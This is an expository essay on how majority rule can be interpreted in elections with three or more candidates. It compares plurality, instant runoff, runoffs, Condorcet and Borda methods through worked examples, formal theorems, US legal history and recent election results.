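# What majority rule requires when there are more than two candidates

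## From two candidates to three: the terms and a worked election

Majority rule is the principle that when the members of a group disagree, the larger part decides for all of them. Committees, legislatures and electorates rely on it. With two candidates, whoever gets more than half of the votes wins. But many elections for a president, a mayor or a single seat in parliament have three or more candidates. The votes may then split so that nobody gets more than half, and people who all accept majority rule can disagree about who should win.

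Majority rule has three competing readings when there are more than two candidates. The first requires the winner to have more than half of the voters' first preferences, where a voter's first preference is the candidate they rank highest. The second requires the winner to be able to beat each rival in a head-to-head vote. The third requires a mandate, which is a claim to govern based on enough voters having positively chosen the winner, beyond preferring the winner to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* attributes the difficulty to the phrase "supported by more than 50 percent of the voters", which is clear for two candidates but ambiguous for more.

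The question belongs to democratic theory and to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, examined the question in a 1785 essay, and several of the field's terms are named after him.

### Two candidates

The best-known defence of majority rule is a theorem about a choice between two options. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) supposed that each voter backs X, backs Y or abstains, and that the result is a win for X, a win for Y or a tie. He proved that simple majority rule, under which the option with more backers wins, is the only rule that meets four conditions.

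Two of the conditions concern equality. The rule must treat voters equally (anonymity), so the result depends only on how many votes each side gets, not on who casts them. It must also treat the candidates equally (neutrality), so if every supporter of X moved to Y and every supporter of Y moved to X, the result would flip. The rule must give a definite outcome, meaning exactly one result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes. Finally, it must respond positively: if X is winning or tied and one voter shifts toward X while the others keep their votes, X must win.

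No condition on the list is redundant. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a rule for each condition that breaks it and keeps the other three. Counting one person's ballot twice breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds of the vote for X, so that Y can win with just over one third, breaks neutrality. Adopting both options after a tied vote breaks the requirement of a single outcome. Unanimity rule breaks positive responsiveness, because one more vote for X usually doesn't resolve a deadlock.

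The proof starts from anonymity, which means that the result can depend only on the counts. If X won when the counts were equal, then swapping every vote would make Y win, by neutrality. But the swap would leave the counts unchanged, so the result could not change either. Equal counts must therefore give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra vote for X then makes X the winner, and further votes for X keep it so. By neutrality, the same holds for Y.

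Even with two candidates, the meaning of "more than half" depends on whether abstainers count. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, contrasts simple majority rule with a rule that requires more than half of all voters, including abstainers. If 45 people back X, 40 back Y and 15 abstain, X wins under simple majority rule but falls short under the stricter rule. The stricter rule fails May's conditions because, when X and Y have 40 votes each and 20 people abstain, one more vote for X does not break the deadlock. The two rules give the same result when nobody abstains. In elections, an absolute majority usually means more than half of the valid ballots.

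Another argument starts from a voter who does not yet know what questions will come up. Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a group should have to agree before a policy binds everyone. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that if future preferences are unknown and members vote independently, simple majority rule gives a typical member the smallest chance of backing a motion that fails or opposing one that passes. This result is now called the Rae-Taylor theorem. Lagerspetz, in *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*, illustrates it with five voters and the 32 equally likely ways they can vote yes or no. A given voter gets their way in 22 of the 32 cases if three votes carry a motion, in 20 if it takes four, and in 17 if it takes all five.

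The assumption of independence matters a good deal. Hyland, in *Majority rule*, imagines a community of Reds and Blues in which each group always votes as a block, so a member of the smaller group is never on the winning side. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that when preferences are correlated, another rule can be better for every voter, judged before the vote.

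Condorcet's jury theorem treats a vote as a search for the right answer. It assumes that one of the two options is better and that each voter independently has the same chance of picking it, above one half but short of certainty. Under these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, add the assumption that both options are equally likely at the outset to be the better one. Novak (2014), in *Majority Rule*, also thinks the argument is weak because many political decisions are moral ones, and the theorem applies only if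 there is a fact for the voters to be right about.

The remaining standard argument appeals to self-determination. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that people in a society are free to the extent that its rules match their own will. Complete agreement is out of reach, so the best available rule is the one that leaves the fewest people living under a decision they opposed. In Lagerspetz's reconstruction, if fewer than half can carry a decision, more than half may have to put up with it, and if a decision needs three quarters, almost three quarters may want a change and not get it. Under simple majority rule, the disappointed are always fewer than half. This holds only for people who vote. Novak notes that with 100 people eligible and a quorum of 51, 26 votes can pass a proposal that most of the 100 might have rejected. She accepts the arguments from equality and self-determination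 only where the rule requires more than half of everyone entitled to vote.

All four arguments compare only two options, so they cannot distinguish between voting rules that agree in that case but behave very differently when there are more candidates. WhyDoMath's *Generalizing Majority Rule* shows that if only two people stand and the number of voters is odd, several such rules, including some that use rankings or points, pick the same winner as majority rule. An argument for majority rule between two candidates therefore supports every one of these rules, as long as only two people stand. Choosing among them for three candidates takes further argument, such as an extension of May's theorem.

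### The 40-35-25 election

Suppose that 100 voters rank three candidates as follows.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

An absolute majority requires 51 first preferences, and no candidate has that many. A has a plurality, which is the largest number of first preferences, even if it is less than half. The rule that elects the candidate with a plurality is also called plurality, and under it A wins with 40. Britain, Canada and India use this rule for their lower houses, according to *Electoral Systems Used around the World* (Shahandashti, 2016).

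In instant runoff, which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, officials remove the candidate with the fewest first preferences and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the highest-ranked remaining candidate. They repeat this until someone has more than half of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. Australia elects its lower house this way, and Ireland its president. Here, C is eliminated first. All 25 of C's voters ranked B second, so B rises from 35 votes to 60 and beats A, who has 40.

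The same ballots show how any two candidates would fare against each other. X has a pairwise majority over Y if more voters rank X above Y than rank Y above X.

| Pair | Result | Voters on the larger side |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 60 to 40 | B's 35 and C's 25 |
| C against B | 65 to 35 | A's 40 and C's 25 |
| B against A | 60 to 40 | B's 35 and C's 25 |

C has a pairwise majority over every rival, so it is the Condorcet winner. A loses to every rival, so it is the Condorcet loser. The order by first preferences (A, B, C) is the reverse of the order by head-to-head results (C, B, A). *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* (Miller 1997) gives an example with the same pattern, using British parties. Labour has the most first preferences (46), the Conservatives (34) win the runoff, and the Liberals (20) beat both other parties head to head.

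The three rules do not always produce three different winners. If C's 25 voters had put A second instead of B, A would have won the instant runoff as well, by 65 to 35, but C would still have beaten each rival head to head. The Democracy Reform Primer Series' *Condorcet Voting*, which argues for electing Condorcet winners, opens with an election of that kind. If 11 of B's 35 voters had put A first, A would have had 51 first preferences and would have won under all three rules.

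Sixty voters rank both B and C above A. They are a majority, and A wins under plurality only because 35 of them vote for B and 25 for C. They could defeat A by all voting for the same candidate, but they would first have to agree on which one, and some of them would have to abandon their favourite.

As Miller observes, a candidate with more than half of the first preferences beats everyone through one identifiable majority, the people who put that candidate first. A candidate who is only a Condorcet winner, such as C, beats different rivals through different majorities. C defeats A with the help of B's voters and defeats B with the help of A's voters, so only C's own 25 belong to both majorities. Much of the later argument over whether C is "the majority's choice" is about how to interpret this difference.

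Those 25 voters are also C's core support, meaning the voters who rank C above every other serious contender. When only the three serious contenders stand, each candidate's core support equals their first preferences. The two numbers can differ when minor candidates also stand. If a hopeless fourth candidate took ten of A's first preferences and those ten voters put A second, A would have 30 first preferences but still a core support of 40. Someone who thinks a winner needs a mandate will look first at core support, where C is weakest.

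C does well in the comparisons because C is in the middle. If the candidates are placed on a line in the order A, C, B, every ballot in the election fits it: each voter likes the candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite. Rankings with this structure are called single-peaked, but voters' rankings need not have it. If B's 35 voters had ranked A second and C last, the first preferences would be the same, but A would beat C by 75 to 25, C would beat B by 65 to 35, and B would beat A by 60 to 40. Pairwise majorities that run in a circle like this are called a cycle, and when a cycle includes all the candidates, there is no Condorcet winner.

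The example also helps define three criteria for testing voting rules. Under the majority criterion, a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first must win. No candidate in the 40-35-25 election has that many first-place votes, so the criterion allows any of the three to win. Plurality and instant runoff both meet the majority criterion in every election.

The mutual majority criterion extends the idea to groups of candidates. If more than half of the voters rank every member of some group above everyone outside it, the winner must come from that group. The 60 voters rank B and C above A, so the winner must be B or C, and plurality violates the criterion by electing A. Instant runoff always satisfies it, because as members of the favoured group are eliminated, the majority's ballots move to the remaining members, until the last one left holds more than half.

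The Condorcet criterion requires a voting rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Here that is C, and both plurality and instant runoff fail the criterion because they elect someone else. A Condorcet method is any voting rule that meets the criterion, whatever it does in elections that have no Condorcet winner. Every Condorcet method also meets the majority criterion, since a candidate with more than half of the first preferences beats each rival with those votes alone. But a rule can meet the majority criterion without being a Condorcet method, as plurality and instant runoff do.

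All these results assume that voters rank the candidates honestly. That is safe with two candidates, because under simple majority rule nobody can gain by voting for the candidate they like less, but it is not safe with three. A's 40 supporters prefer C to B, but if they vote honestly, instant runoff elects B. If eight of them put C first instead, the first preferences become 32 for A, 35 for B and 33 for C. A is then eliminated and C beats B by 65 to 35, which all 40 prefer. Miller finds that Labour's voters could gain in the same way in his British example, and adds that no voting procedure for three or more candidates is immune to manipulation.

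### Support, voters and fallbacks

People arguing about who should win such an election often treat three questions as one: what counts as support for a candidate, which voters count in a comparison, and what to do when no candidate qualifies.

The same ballots give different correct totals depending on what counts as support. If only first preferences count, A has 40, B has 35 and C has 25. If a lower preference counts once the candidates ranked above it are eliminated, B has 60 after C is eliminated. If every ranking of one candidate above another counts as support in the contest between those two, C has 60 against A and 65 against B.

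The choice is hard partly because a ranking records the order of preferences but not their strength. The 40 voters who put C second may like C almost as much as A, or may dislike C only a little less than they dislike B, and their ballots would be the same either way. Hyland raises the problem with just two options, where 51 per cent of voters slightly prefer the first but it would be a disaster for the other 49 per cent. He sees a plausible case that the second option is "more preferred" overall, but doubts that any institution could measure intensity reliably, and notes that strong feeling sometimes reflects a lack of thought. Those doubts apply equally to guesses about how much A's voters like C.

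When every voter ranks every candidate, the question of which voters to count doesn't arise. It does arise if 12 of C's 25 voters rank only C. When C is eliminated from an instant runoff, those 12 ballots are exhausted, meaning that they rank none of the remaining candidates. B then receives 13 transfers and beats A by 48 to 40. B has a majority of the 88 ballots still in play (55 per cent) but not of the 100 valid ballots (48 per cent). B's pairwise majority over A also shrinks to 48 against 40, because the 12 voters who ranked only C are not counted in that comparison. There is no longer a mutual majority, because only 48 voters rank both B and C above A.

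Sometimes the winner has a majority by either measure. Shahandashti reproduces the count for mayor of Derwent Valley in Tasmania in 2014, where 3,878 people cast valid ballots and the leading candidate began with 1,632 first preferences, or 42 per cent. By the final round, 223 ballots had exhausted. The same candidate finished with 2,172 votes, or 59 per cent of the ballots still in play and 56 per cent of all valid ballots.

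A standard for winning is different from a fallback, which decides elections in which nobody meets the standard. In the 40-35-25 election, nobody meets the first-preference standard, but someone still has to be elected. One fallback is to elect the plurality winner, A. Another is to hold a second vote between the leading two, as in French presidential elections, which B would win if people did not change their minds. Some countries let a candidate win in the first round with less than half the vote if they reach a set share and a set lead over the runner-up. With a threshold of 40 per cent and no required lead, A would win at once. With a required lead of ten points, A, who is only five points ahead, would face B in a second round and lose. The head-to-head standard picks out C here, but it too needs a fallback for cycles. A mandate standard also needs one for elections in which no candidate's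 core support is large enough.

Because the questions are separate, people who argue about rules may agree more, or less, than they appear to. Two people who both think that only first preferences count may still disagree about A and B if one would elect the front-runner and the other would hold a runoff between the top two. Two people who both want B to win may have different reasons. One may count the 25 transferred ballots as support for B as good as any other, while the other sees them only as a way to settle an election in which no candidate had enough votes.

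## The view that a majority means more than half of first preferences

Some people accept B's win in the 40-35-25 election as a way to settle the matter but would not call B the majority's choice. They usually hold the most literal of the three readings, that a candidate has a majority only when more than half the voters rank that candidate first.

### A single majority

Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank X first. The same 55 people then prefer X to every other candidate. X's claim to victory does not depend on how the other 45 rank the candidates or on who would win a hypothetical contest. Only one candidate can be the first choice of more than half the voters. Under plurality or instant runoff, the 55 can also vote honestly without risk, because X wins however the other 45 vote.

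The argument from self-determination for two candidates applies with little change to more than two. Kelsen wanted as few people as possible to live under a decision they had opposed. If X wins, 55 people get their first choice, compared with at most 45 if anyone else wins.

A Condorcet winner may be supported by a different majority against each opponent. C's two majorities in the 40-35-25 election share only C's own 25 voters, and with more candidates there may be no overlap at all. In an election with 99 voters and four candidates, suppose P, Q and R are each the first choice of 33 voters, and all 99 rank X second. X beats each of the others by 66 to 33 and is the Condorcet winner, yet no voter belongs to all three majorities or ranks X first. Someone who holds the first-preference view will say that these are majorities against P, Q and R rather than a majority for X.

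### When nobody has more than half

The main difficulty with this view is that often no candidate has more than half of first preferences. This is fairly unusual in American general elections, where two parties take most of the vote. In *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms*, Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson (2026) counted two senators, one governor and 17 members of the House of Representatives (about 4 per cent of the House) who won that November with less than half of the vote.

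Party primaries attract larger fields. In *Fewest votes wins*, Huang and Otis (2026) found 125 candidates for Congress or statewide office who won their 2026 primaries with less than half of the vote, 93 of them in House races. That was 79 per cent more than in 2024. Two of the House nominees, Jim Schwartzel in Florida and Daniel Biss in Illinois, won with 29 per cent in districts safe for their parties. Both studies come from FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting.

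The strictest response when no candidate wins a majority is to elect nobody, as several American states once did. Pildes and Parsons (2021) explain in *The Legality of Ranked-Choice Voting* that early state constitutions often required an absolute majority, and people called a vote without one a "no-choice election". Depending on the office, either the voters tried again or the legislature chose. Massachusetts needed twelve ballots to fill one office, and one of its seats in Congress stayed empty for a full two-year term. A contest for Congress in Vermont went through ten runoffs and ended only when one of the candidates died.

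Repeating the vote did not necessarily create more agreement. Opponents of the rule pointed out that the eventual winner often had fewer votes than the leader in the first ballot, because the other side's voters had stopped turning up. Leaving the choice to the legislature also caused problems in Rhode Island, where no candidate for governor won a majority in four elections between 1889 and 1893. The Democrat had more votes than the Republican in 1889, 1890 and 1891, but the legislature chose the Democrat only once. In 1893 the two chambers could not agree, and the previous governor stayed in office. Voters then replaced the majority requirement with plurality by 26,703 votes to 3,331.

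### Plurality as the fallback

Plurality rule removes the deadlock, though theorists of democracy tend to think poorly of it. In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List (2006) extended May's theorem to plurality rule with any number of candidates, provided that each voter names one candidate or abstains.

Goodin and List use May's four conditions, of which only positive responsiveness needs restating for more than two candidates. The restated condition requires a candidate who is winning or tied to win outright if one or more voters switch to that candidate from another and everyone else votes as before. Goodin and List proved that plurality is the only rule that meets all four.

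The 40-35-25 election illustrates the proof. Because the rule treats voters equally, only the first-preference totals matter: 40 for A, 35 for B and 25 for C. Suppose some rule elects B. If A and B trade totals, so that A has 35 and B has 40, A must now win, because the rule treats candidates equally. But B was already winning and has gained five votes from A, so B must still win. This contradiction means no rule meeting the conditions can elect B. The same reasoning excludes any candidate who has fewer votes than another. If two candidates share the highest total, trading their totals changes nothing, so the result must be a tie.

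Goodin and List argue only that a society that uses ballots with a single name on them should count them by plurality. They do not defend the use of such ballots. These ballots lack the rankings needed to apply the Condorcet criterion. Cycles cannot appear in the count either, though they may still exist in the voters' preferences.

Goodin and List repeat an example by the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn in which 34 voters rank the options x, y, z; 33 rank them y, z, x; and 33 rank them z, y, x. Plurality elects x, even though 66 voters put it last. Nobody puts y last, and y beats both of the others head to head. Goodin and List also show that if voters can approve of as many candidates as they like, similar conditions lead instead to the rule that the candidate with the most approvals wins.

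The concession's importance depends on whether lower preferences count as support. Someone who thinks they don't would ignore them even on ranked ballots, so for that person the theorem is a reason to use plurality there too. For anyone else, the theorem identifies the best way to count ballots that leave out relevant evidence of support.

The 2026 results show roughly how much can depend on the missing evidence. The table uses the vote totals that Buskey and colleagues collected on 24 November. The last column gives the share of the third candidate's voters that the runner-up would have needed to overtake the winner, if all of those voters had chosen between the leading two.

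| Race | Winner | Runner-up | Third | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, Tennessee | Blackburn, 45.5% | Green, 43.0% | Hatley, 9.3% | 63% |
| Senate, Mississippi | Colom, 49.4% | Hyde-Smith, 48.5% | Pinkins, 2.1% | 70% |
| Senate, Montana | Alme, 48.2% | Bodnar, 37.7% | Bankhead, 12.3% | 93% |
| House, North Carolina 3rd district | Smith, 49.4% | Murphy, 49.3% | Cavender, 1.3% | 54% |

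In every race the third candidate had more votes than the gap between the leading two, but that alone does not show that another winner was likely. In the North Carolina race, a modest lean among 3,004 Libertarian voters would have been enough to change the winner. In Montana, Bodnar, an independent, would have needed nearly all of the Democrat's voters to win.

### A second round

Another fallback is to hold a second vote with fewer candidates. The French constitution of 1793, which never took effect, required an absolute majority to elect deputies. If nobody reached it, voters were to choose between the two people with the most votes, according to the text in Amis de Robespierre's *acte constitutionnel 10 aout 93*. Barnett, a mathematician at Colorado State University Pueblo, notes that some local assemblies had already used this procedure to choose delegates to the National Convention.

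A second round guarantees that someone gets more than half of the votes only if it is limited to two candidates, and even then they could tie. *Une curiosité historique*, a study of elections in Geneva, explains that Swiss cantons generally require an absolute majority in the first round when they elect their governments but only a plurality in the second. Most cantons also let new candidates enter the second round.

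In the 40-35-25 election, A and B advance to the final, and B wins by 60 to 40. Unlike in an instant runoff, this last contest takes place as a separate vote, and C's 25 voters have to decide whether to turn out for B. That makes B's majority less hypothetical, but it still depends on who reached the final. C would have beaten either A or B there, so A is the only candidate who could not have won a majority against either opponent.

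*Methods of the Second Class*, part of a paper that the mathematician Edward Nanson gave to the Royal Society of Victoria in 1882, raises two doubts about the winner's majority in a two-round election. Some first-round voters may not vote in the second round, and those who do may feel that neither finalist represents them and that they have only "a choice of evils". Nanson still thought the system was a great improvement on plurality. With three candidates, it can never elect the Condorcet loser, who would lose any final. If there is a Condorcet winner, the system can fail to elect that candidate only by eliminating them in the first round.

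Nanson's verdict reflects his own idea of a majority. He began from the condition, in a passage that the parliamentary paper *Parliamentary boundaries (Ireland)* reprinted, that no method should be able to produce a result contrary to the majority's wishes, and he tested this by comparing the candidates two at a time. Someone who holds the first-preference view need not agree that removing C is an error, since C had the fewest first preferences.

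### Adding second preferences

A third fallback keeps every candidate in the race and counts more of each ballot. Condorcet proposed a version in 1793, and Geneva seems to have used it for some time. *Condorcet's Practical Method*, another part of Nanson's paper, describes how it works with three candidates. Officials count first preferences, and a candidate with an absolute majority wins. If nobody has one, they add every second preference at full value, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

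According to Nanson, the Geneva mathematician Lhuilier was apparently the first to see what was wrong with this view. Nanson's own example has 16 voters.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 5 | C | B | A |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A and C have seven first preferences each and B has two, so nobody has the nine needed for a majority. Once the second preferences are added, B has 12, A has 11 and C has 9. B wins, despite having the fewest first preferences and being the Condorcet loser (nine of the 16 voters prefer A to B, and nine prefer C to B).

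With three candidates and complete rankings, the new totals always add up to twice the number of voters, so the leader's total must be at least two thirds of the number of voters. More than one candidate can also pass half. In the 40-35-25 election, C gets 100 and B gets 60. Each total counts the voters who put that candidate in their top two, and A's 40 voters count for both A and C, so passing half isn't the kind of majority the fallback was supposed to supply.

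In the United States, James W. Bucklin of Grand Junction, Colorado, promoted a similar system in the early twentieth century. Under Bucklin voting, if no candidate has a majority of first preferences, officials add second preferences, then third preferences if necessary, until at least one candidate passes half. The candidate with the highest total wins. When some states began to hold primaries, they considered such systems as a way to avoid weak plurality winners and expensive runoffs with low turnout. FairVote describes a version that added second preferences only to the totals of the two candidates with the most first preferences. In the 40-35-25 election, that version elects B with 60, while ordinary Bucklin voting elects C.

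Marking a second preference can also help defeat a voter's first choice. In Nanson's example, if two of the five voters who ranked A first and B second had marked no second preference, B would have had 10 votes and A would have won with 11. Voters who notice this have a reason to mark only one name, and if everyone does so, the system becomes plurality voting. In Cleveland's 1921 mayoral election, 72 per cent of voters marked only one name.

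### When a similar candidate enters

Another objection to the first-preference view is that a new candidate can remove an existing majority even if no voter changes their mind about the original candidates. Suppose that 55 voters prefer X to Y and 45 prefer Y to X, so X has a majority. Then Z, whose views are close to X's, joins the race. Of X's 55 supporters, 30 now rank the candidates X, Z, Y and 25 rank them Z, X, Y, while the other 45 voters put Y first. X no longer has a majority, and Y wins under plurality with 45 votes.

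Axios reported that groups aligned with the two main American parties had spent more than $16.5 million promoting independent and minor-party candidates in the 2026 congressional races. Buskey and colleagues explain that the groups aimed to draw votes away from the opposing main party.

The mutual majority criterion solves this problem. The 55 voters rank both X and Z above Y, so the criterion requires the winner to be X or Z. This keeps the appeal of the original argument, because the claim still belongs to one identifiable group, larger than all the others together, whose members all rank these candidates above everyone else. However, the group can no longer settle the election alone, since its members disagree about X and Z. The criterion also relies on second preferences, so someone who adopts it can no longer say that lower preferences never count as support.

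With more candidates, the two-round system can still violate the criterion. If a majority of 54 voters splits evenly among three candidates, each gets 18 votes. Two rivals with 24 and 22 votes then reach the final, although the 54 voters rank both below all three of the others. Nanson thought the two-round system was safe in a contest between two parties if neither ran more than two candidates. If 54 voters split between one party's two candidates and 46 between the other's, the larger party's stronger candidate has at least 27 votes and the smaller party's weaker one has at most 23. The larger party therefore has at least one candidate in the final, and it wins if its voters stay loyal. Instant runoff meets the criterion without a limit on the number of candidates.

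The repair works only while the group is solid. If six of X's 30 voters move Y up to second place, just above Z, only 49 voters rank both X and Z above Y. Electing Y then no longer violates the criterion, even though 55 voters still prefer X to Y. Anyone who thinks X should beat Y here has to rely on the head-to-head comparison.

### Majority and plurality in law

Pildes and Parsons found that 39 US state constitutions give at least some offices to the candidate with a plurality or the "highest number" of votes. Only the Vermont and Mississippi constitutions still require a majority for statewide office. In Vermont, the legislature chooses if nobody has a majority. It usually picks the leading candidate, but in 1976 it chose the runner-up for lieutenant governor. Mississippi adopted its requirement in 1890, in a constitution designed to suppress the Black vote. Where a white majority votes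 along racial lines, a majority requirement lets white voters who split among several candidates regroup behind one of them. Under a 2020 amendment, the state holds a runoff if nobody gets a majority.

A majority requirement also leaves open which total the winner needs more than half of. Pildes and Parsons imagine a town with 10,000 registered voters, 5,000 of whom cast a ballot. A tax proposal gets 1,000 votes in favour and 900 against, and the other 3,100 voters leave the question blank. The proposal has a majority only if the total excludes the blank ballots. In elections to office, courts generally count only the votes for that office. Nineteenth-century defenders of repeated ballots similarly argued that people who stayed at home had waived their right to take part.

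Ranked ballots make the problem harder because some of them may be exhausted before the last round. Pildes and Parsons would normally leave those ballots out of the total, unless the wording of the law requires otherwise or the ballot limits how many candidates a voter can rank. Texas officials took the first-preference view in 2001, when the secretary of state advised that Austin could not use instant runoff because "majority" in the state's election code meant more than half of the votes as originally cast, before any transfers. Pildes and Parsons reply that a city could accept that definition and still use ranked ballots, holding a separate runoff whenever the winner fell short.

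Plurality clauses have led to a dispute about what a vote is. In 1941 the highest court in Massachusetts reasoned that a ranked system for city elections in Cambridge was consistent with plurality, because each voter had only one effective vote and the ranking was an instruction about which candidate should receive it. In 2017 the justices of Maine's highest court advised that instant runoff conflicts with the state constitution, under which the candidate who first obtains a plurality wins. Further rounds of counting, they reasoned, could take the office away from someone who had already won it. Neither statement was binding, because the plurality clause in Massachusetts did not cover city councillors and the Maine justices were giving an advisory opinion.

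Pildes and Parsons think the Maine justices were wrong. States adopted plurality clauses to end no-choice elections, and instant runoff always produces a winner from a single election. Pildes and Parsons also point out that if only the first count matters, a transferred vote could not satisfy a majority clause either, so the justices' reasoning depends on the assumption that a vote is a first preference and has little to do with the word "plurality". Parsons represented FairVote in the Maine case, but the point holds regardless, since a phrase such as "highest number of votes" does not specify whether a vote can be transferred. After the opinion, Maine kept instant runoff for primaries and for general elections to Congress, but not for general elections for governor or the state legislature.

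## The view that a majority means winning every head-to-head comparison

A ballot that names only A shows that the voter prefers A to B and A to C, but not how the voter would choose between B and C. Condorcet called such a judgment incomplete, and in his 1785 essay he used an example with 60 voters to show how much the missing information can matter. Guilbaud (1952) gives the figures in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*.

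| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 16 | C | B | A |
| 19 | B | C | A |

Of the 60 voters, 23 rank A first, 19 rank B first and 18 rank C first, so A wins under plurality. But 35 voters prefer B to A and 37 prefer C to A, so A is the Condorcet loser. C also beats B by 41 to 19, which makes C the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first preferences. Instant runoff would eliminate C and elect B over A by 35 to 25. The 40-35-25 election has the same pattern.

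Condorcet's method breaks each ranking into judgments about pairs. A voter who ranks the candidates A, C, B prefers A to C, C to B and A to B. Condorcet counted the voters on each side of every pair and took the larger side's view as the majority's. Here the majority's views form a single order, with C first, B second and A third.

Condorcet justified the method by asking what it means to be elected: "Is it not to be judged preferable to the competition?" With two candidates, the winner is the one more voters prefer. With three, he required the winner to pass the same test against each rival.

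Guilbaud explains that when there are only two candidates, the one who pleases the most voters also disappoints the fewest. If 60 per cent back one candidate, the other 40 per cent are disappointed. With three candidates, one can please the most voters while another disappoints the fewest. In Condorcet's example, A has the most first preferences, but 35 voters rank A last, and nobody ranks C last.

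### The overridden majority

If B wins the 40-35-25 election, as instant runoff requires, 65 of the 100 voters would rather have C. If A wins, 60 voters would rather have C. If C wins, 75 voters would rather have someone else, but 40 of them want A and 35 want B. Each group prefers C to the other group's favourite, so no majority agrees on a replacement for C.

Edward Foley, an American election lawyer, relies on this argument in *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, published in the Harvard ALI Social Impact Review. He reasons that if the Condorcet winner loses, a majority prefers a specific other candidate to the person elected. His example resembles the 40-35-25 election, except that the 25 voters who back Purple, the middle candidate, split 20 to 5 between the other two. Instant runoff elects Red, who beats Blue by 55 to 45 in the last round, although a larger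 majority, 65 voters, prefers Purple to Red.

The argument adapts Kelsen's aim of having as few people as possible live under a decision they opposed. If the Condorcet winner takes office, fewer than half of the voters would prefer any given rival. If anyone else takes office, more than half would prefer the Condorcet winner, provided that every voter ranks every candidate.

In the Democracy Reform Primer Series' guide to Condorcet voting, Foley and Maskin (2025) call the idea that a majority's choice should prevail the "majority will principle". They argue that a voting rule satisfies this principle in every election with a Condorcet winner only if it always elects that candidate. This conclusion follows from their interpretation of "a majority's choice", so it won't persuade someone who thinks a choice means a first preference. They also quote Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1798 of "submitting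 our opinions to the will of the majority", but his remark leaves open which majority should count when there are three candidates.

Still, anyone who elects B has to explain to the 65 voters who prefer C to B why the other 35 should get their way. One possible explanation is that C has too little committed support to govern. The argument also doesn't identify a winner when the pairwise majorities form a cycle that includes every candidate, because then a majority prefers some other candidate to whoever wins.

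### When a third candidate changes the result

Another argument is that the choice between two candidates should depend only on what voters think of those two. Foley and Maskin illustrate this with two scenarios in which the only candidates are Red, Purple and Blue. Each cell lists a group's ranking from best to worst.

| Share of voters | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red, Purple, Blue | Red, Purple, Blue |
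| 25% | Purple, Red, Blue | Purple, Red, Blue |
| 30% | Blue, Purple, Red | Purple, Red, Blue |

In Scenario 1, Purple is the Condorcet winner, beating Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30. But Red wins under plurality with 45 per cent of first preferences. Red also wins under instant runoff and the two-round system, because Purple is eliminated and Red then beats Blue by 70 to 30. In Scenario 2, Blue's supporters rank Blue last instead of first, so Purple has 55 per cent of first preferences and wins under all these rules.

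Every voter ranks Red and Purple in the same order in both scenarios, so Foley and Maskin conclude that if Purple should win in Scenario 2, Red shouldn't win in Scenario 1. Blue shouldn't win there either, since 70 per cent of voters rank Blue last, which leaves Purple as the candidate who should win.

This reasoning assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous in 1951. It requires the choice between Red and Purple to depend only on how voters rank those two against each other. Someone who counts only first preferences can reject this assumption and say that Purple deserves to win in Scenario 2 because 55 per cent of voters put Purple first, which they did not do in Scenario 1. But Blue's supporters then get their least favourite candidate, Red, in Scenario 1, when they could have elected Purple by ranking Purple first.

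Another reason to reject independence is that a third candidate's position might show how strongly a voter feels about the other two. The Borda count uses this information. With three candidates, it gives three points for a first preference, two for a second and one for a third. But nobody in either scenario ranks Blue between Red and Purple, so Blue's position gives no sign that anyone's preference between them is especially strong. The Borda count elects Purple in Scenario 1 too, with 225 points per 100 voters to Red's 215 and Blue's 160.

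*On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) uses a version of independence that the mathematician John Nash proposed, which requires the winner to stay the same if some of the losers leave the ballot. The paper's example has 100 voters and four candidates.

| Number of voters | First preference | Second preference | Third preference | Fourth preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
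| 47 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 49 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | W | X | Y | Z |

Under plurality, Y wins with 49 votes to X's 47. If W withdraws, X wins by 51 to 49. The Borda count also elects Y, but it elects X if Z withdraws, even though nobody ranks Z first. X beats every rival head to head, so a rule that elects the Condorcet winner elects X whether or not W and Z stand.

Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that independence is more controversial than their other conditions. They defend it by arguing that candidates with no chance of winning shouldn't affect the result, and that independence is closely connected to removing the incentive to vote dishonestly. Their practical concern in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (2020) is vote splitting. Donald Trump did not get a majority in any of his first 17 victories in the 2016 Republican primaries, and they blame the mainstream candidates for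 dividing the vote against him.

### The rule that works in the most settings

No rule that follows the majority between two candidates can satisfy Nash's condition in a cycle. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If the rule elects X, Y's withdrawal would change the winner to Z, because Z beats X. The same problem arises if the rule elects Y or Z. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore looked for the rule that meets a set of reasonable conditions across the widest range of preferences.

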